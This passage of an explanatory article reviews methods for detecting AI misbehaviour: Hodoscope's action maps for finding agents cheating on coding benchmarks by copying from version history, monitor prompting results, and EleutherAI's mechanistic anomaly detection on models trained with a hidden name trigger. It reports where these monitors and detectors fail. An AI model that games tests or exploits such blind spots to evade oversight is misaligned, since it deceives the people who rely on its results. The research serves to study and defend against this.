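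For comparison, Zhong and colleagues used HDBSCAN to cluster the other groups' actions, then ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they fitted those clusters. On iQuest this ranking was worse than random order, even though they chose the minimum cluster size that worked best on each test. The best sizes were 128, 256 and 2, and a real user wouldn't know which to choose. Zhong and colleagues suggest that HDBSCAN can't distinguish an isolated odd action from an action that one group repeats often.

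### What the map depends on

Hodoscope's map depends heavily on the summaries. Without them, actions may group by project instead of by purpose, which probably explains why the iQuest cheating moved from third place to 31st. But a short summary can also leave out an important detail. A language model classified one of these uses of the version history as a routine step until the researchers told it about the flaw.

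The projection also affects the results, since t-SNE can create or hide groups. Each repeat of the measurements used a random half of the actions and a new projection. Hodoscope's results were fairly stable across repeats, at least when cheating made up 1% or more of the actions. The position of its first confirmed case had a standard deviation of only about 1 on ImpossibleBench and iQuest, compared with 45 for HDBSCAN on iQuest. Zhong and colleagues warn that behaviour from a single run may not form a visible group.

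The choice of comparison group can hide a problem. If every model had copied from the version history equally often, the difference in density would have been zero. A model will also stand out if it differs from the others in a harmless way.

A team can use the findings to improve automatic monitors, but this doesn't always work. When Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the monitor's instructions, GPT-4o-mini's AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.68. The stronger GPT-5.4-mini's AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.93, perhaps because the model relied too heavily on those examples.

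### Looking inside the model

The research group EleutherAI tested whether a model's activations reveal unusual behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from an "Alice" set, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from a "Bob" set. They trained detectors on easy Alice questions, then tested how well the detectors identified Bob cases among harder questions with new names.

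The simplest detector measures the Mahalanobis distance from the average trusted activation μ:

√((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

where S is the covariance of the trusted activations. It judges each example separately. Other detectors also use the whole batch of test examples. One of these, quantum entropy, adapts SPECTRE's rescaling but takes the clean covariance from the trusted data. Another fits a mixture of two Gaussians, one starting from the trusted data and the other from the test data.

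Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, report these average AUCs:

| Detector | Uses the whole test batch | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Local outlier factor | No | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Quantum entropy | Yes | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | Yes | 0.78 | not reported |

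EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concludes that detectors do better when they use whole batches. That holds for quantum entropy but not for the mixture, the only clustering method in the table. The table may exaggerate the gap, because quantum entropy's figure seems to combine all layers of the network, while the mixture's figure does not. But quantum entropy still scored higher than the mixture when the researchers averaged the AUCs of single layers, by 0.92 to 0.87 on addition, 0.89 to 0.84 on naming a city's hemisphere, and 0.63 to 0.53 on a language inference task. Bob cases were also common in the test data, and a batch with very few anomalies would probably give these methods less signal.

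The averages include some tasks on which the detectors did little or no better than chance, which is an AUC of 0.5. On Llama, their mean AUC was about 0.90 on arithmetic, but 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on text sentiment, even though the model had learned the faulty rules for both. On Mistral, they averaged 0.91 on populations and 0.49 on sentiment.

EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update 2* found that the detectors' success depended largely on the squared distance between the average Alice and Bob activations, divided by the total variance. This ratio was usually smaller in Llama, and Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked well when it was below 0.01. A team can't compute the ratio in advance, because that requires knowing which examples are anomalous.

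Obvious clusters didn't help identify anomalies either. EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update* describes clear clusters in Mistral's first layer that didn't match any distinction the researchers knew of, including normal versus anomalous, true versus false, and easy versus hard.

Using more detectors would probably not have helped much. The AUCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across datasets and layers, so the two detectors mostly failed on the same ones. Methods based on how parts of the network affect the answer failed in somewhat different cases, but combining them with activations in a simple way didn't improve the results.

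The trusted batch also caused problems. In a set of science questions, the answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy ones and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. This harmless difference separated the trusted data from all the test data, and on Mistral the detectors averaged only 0.52. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.
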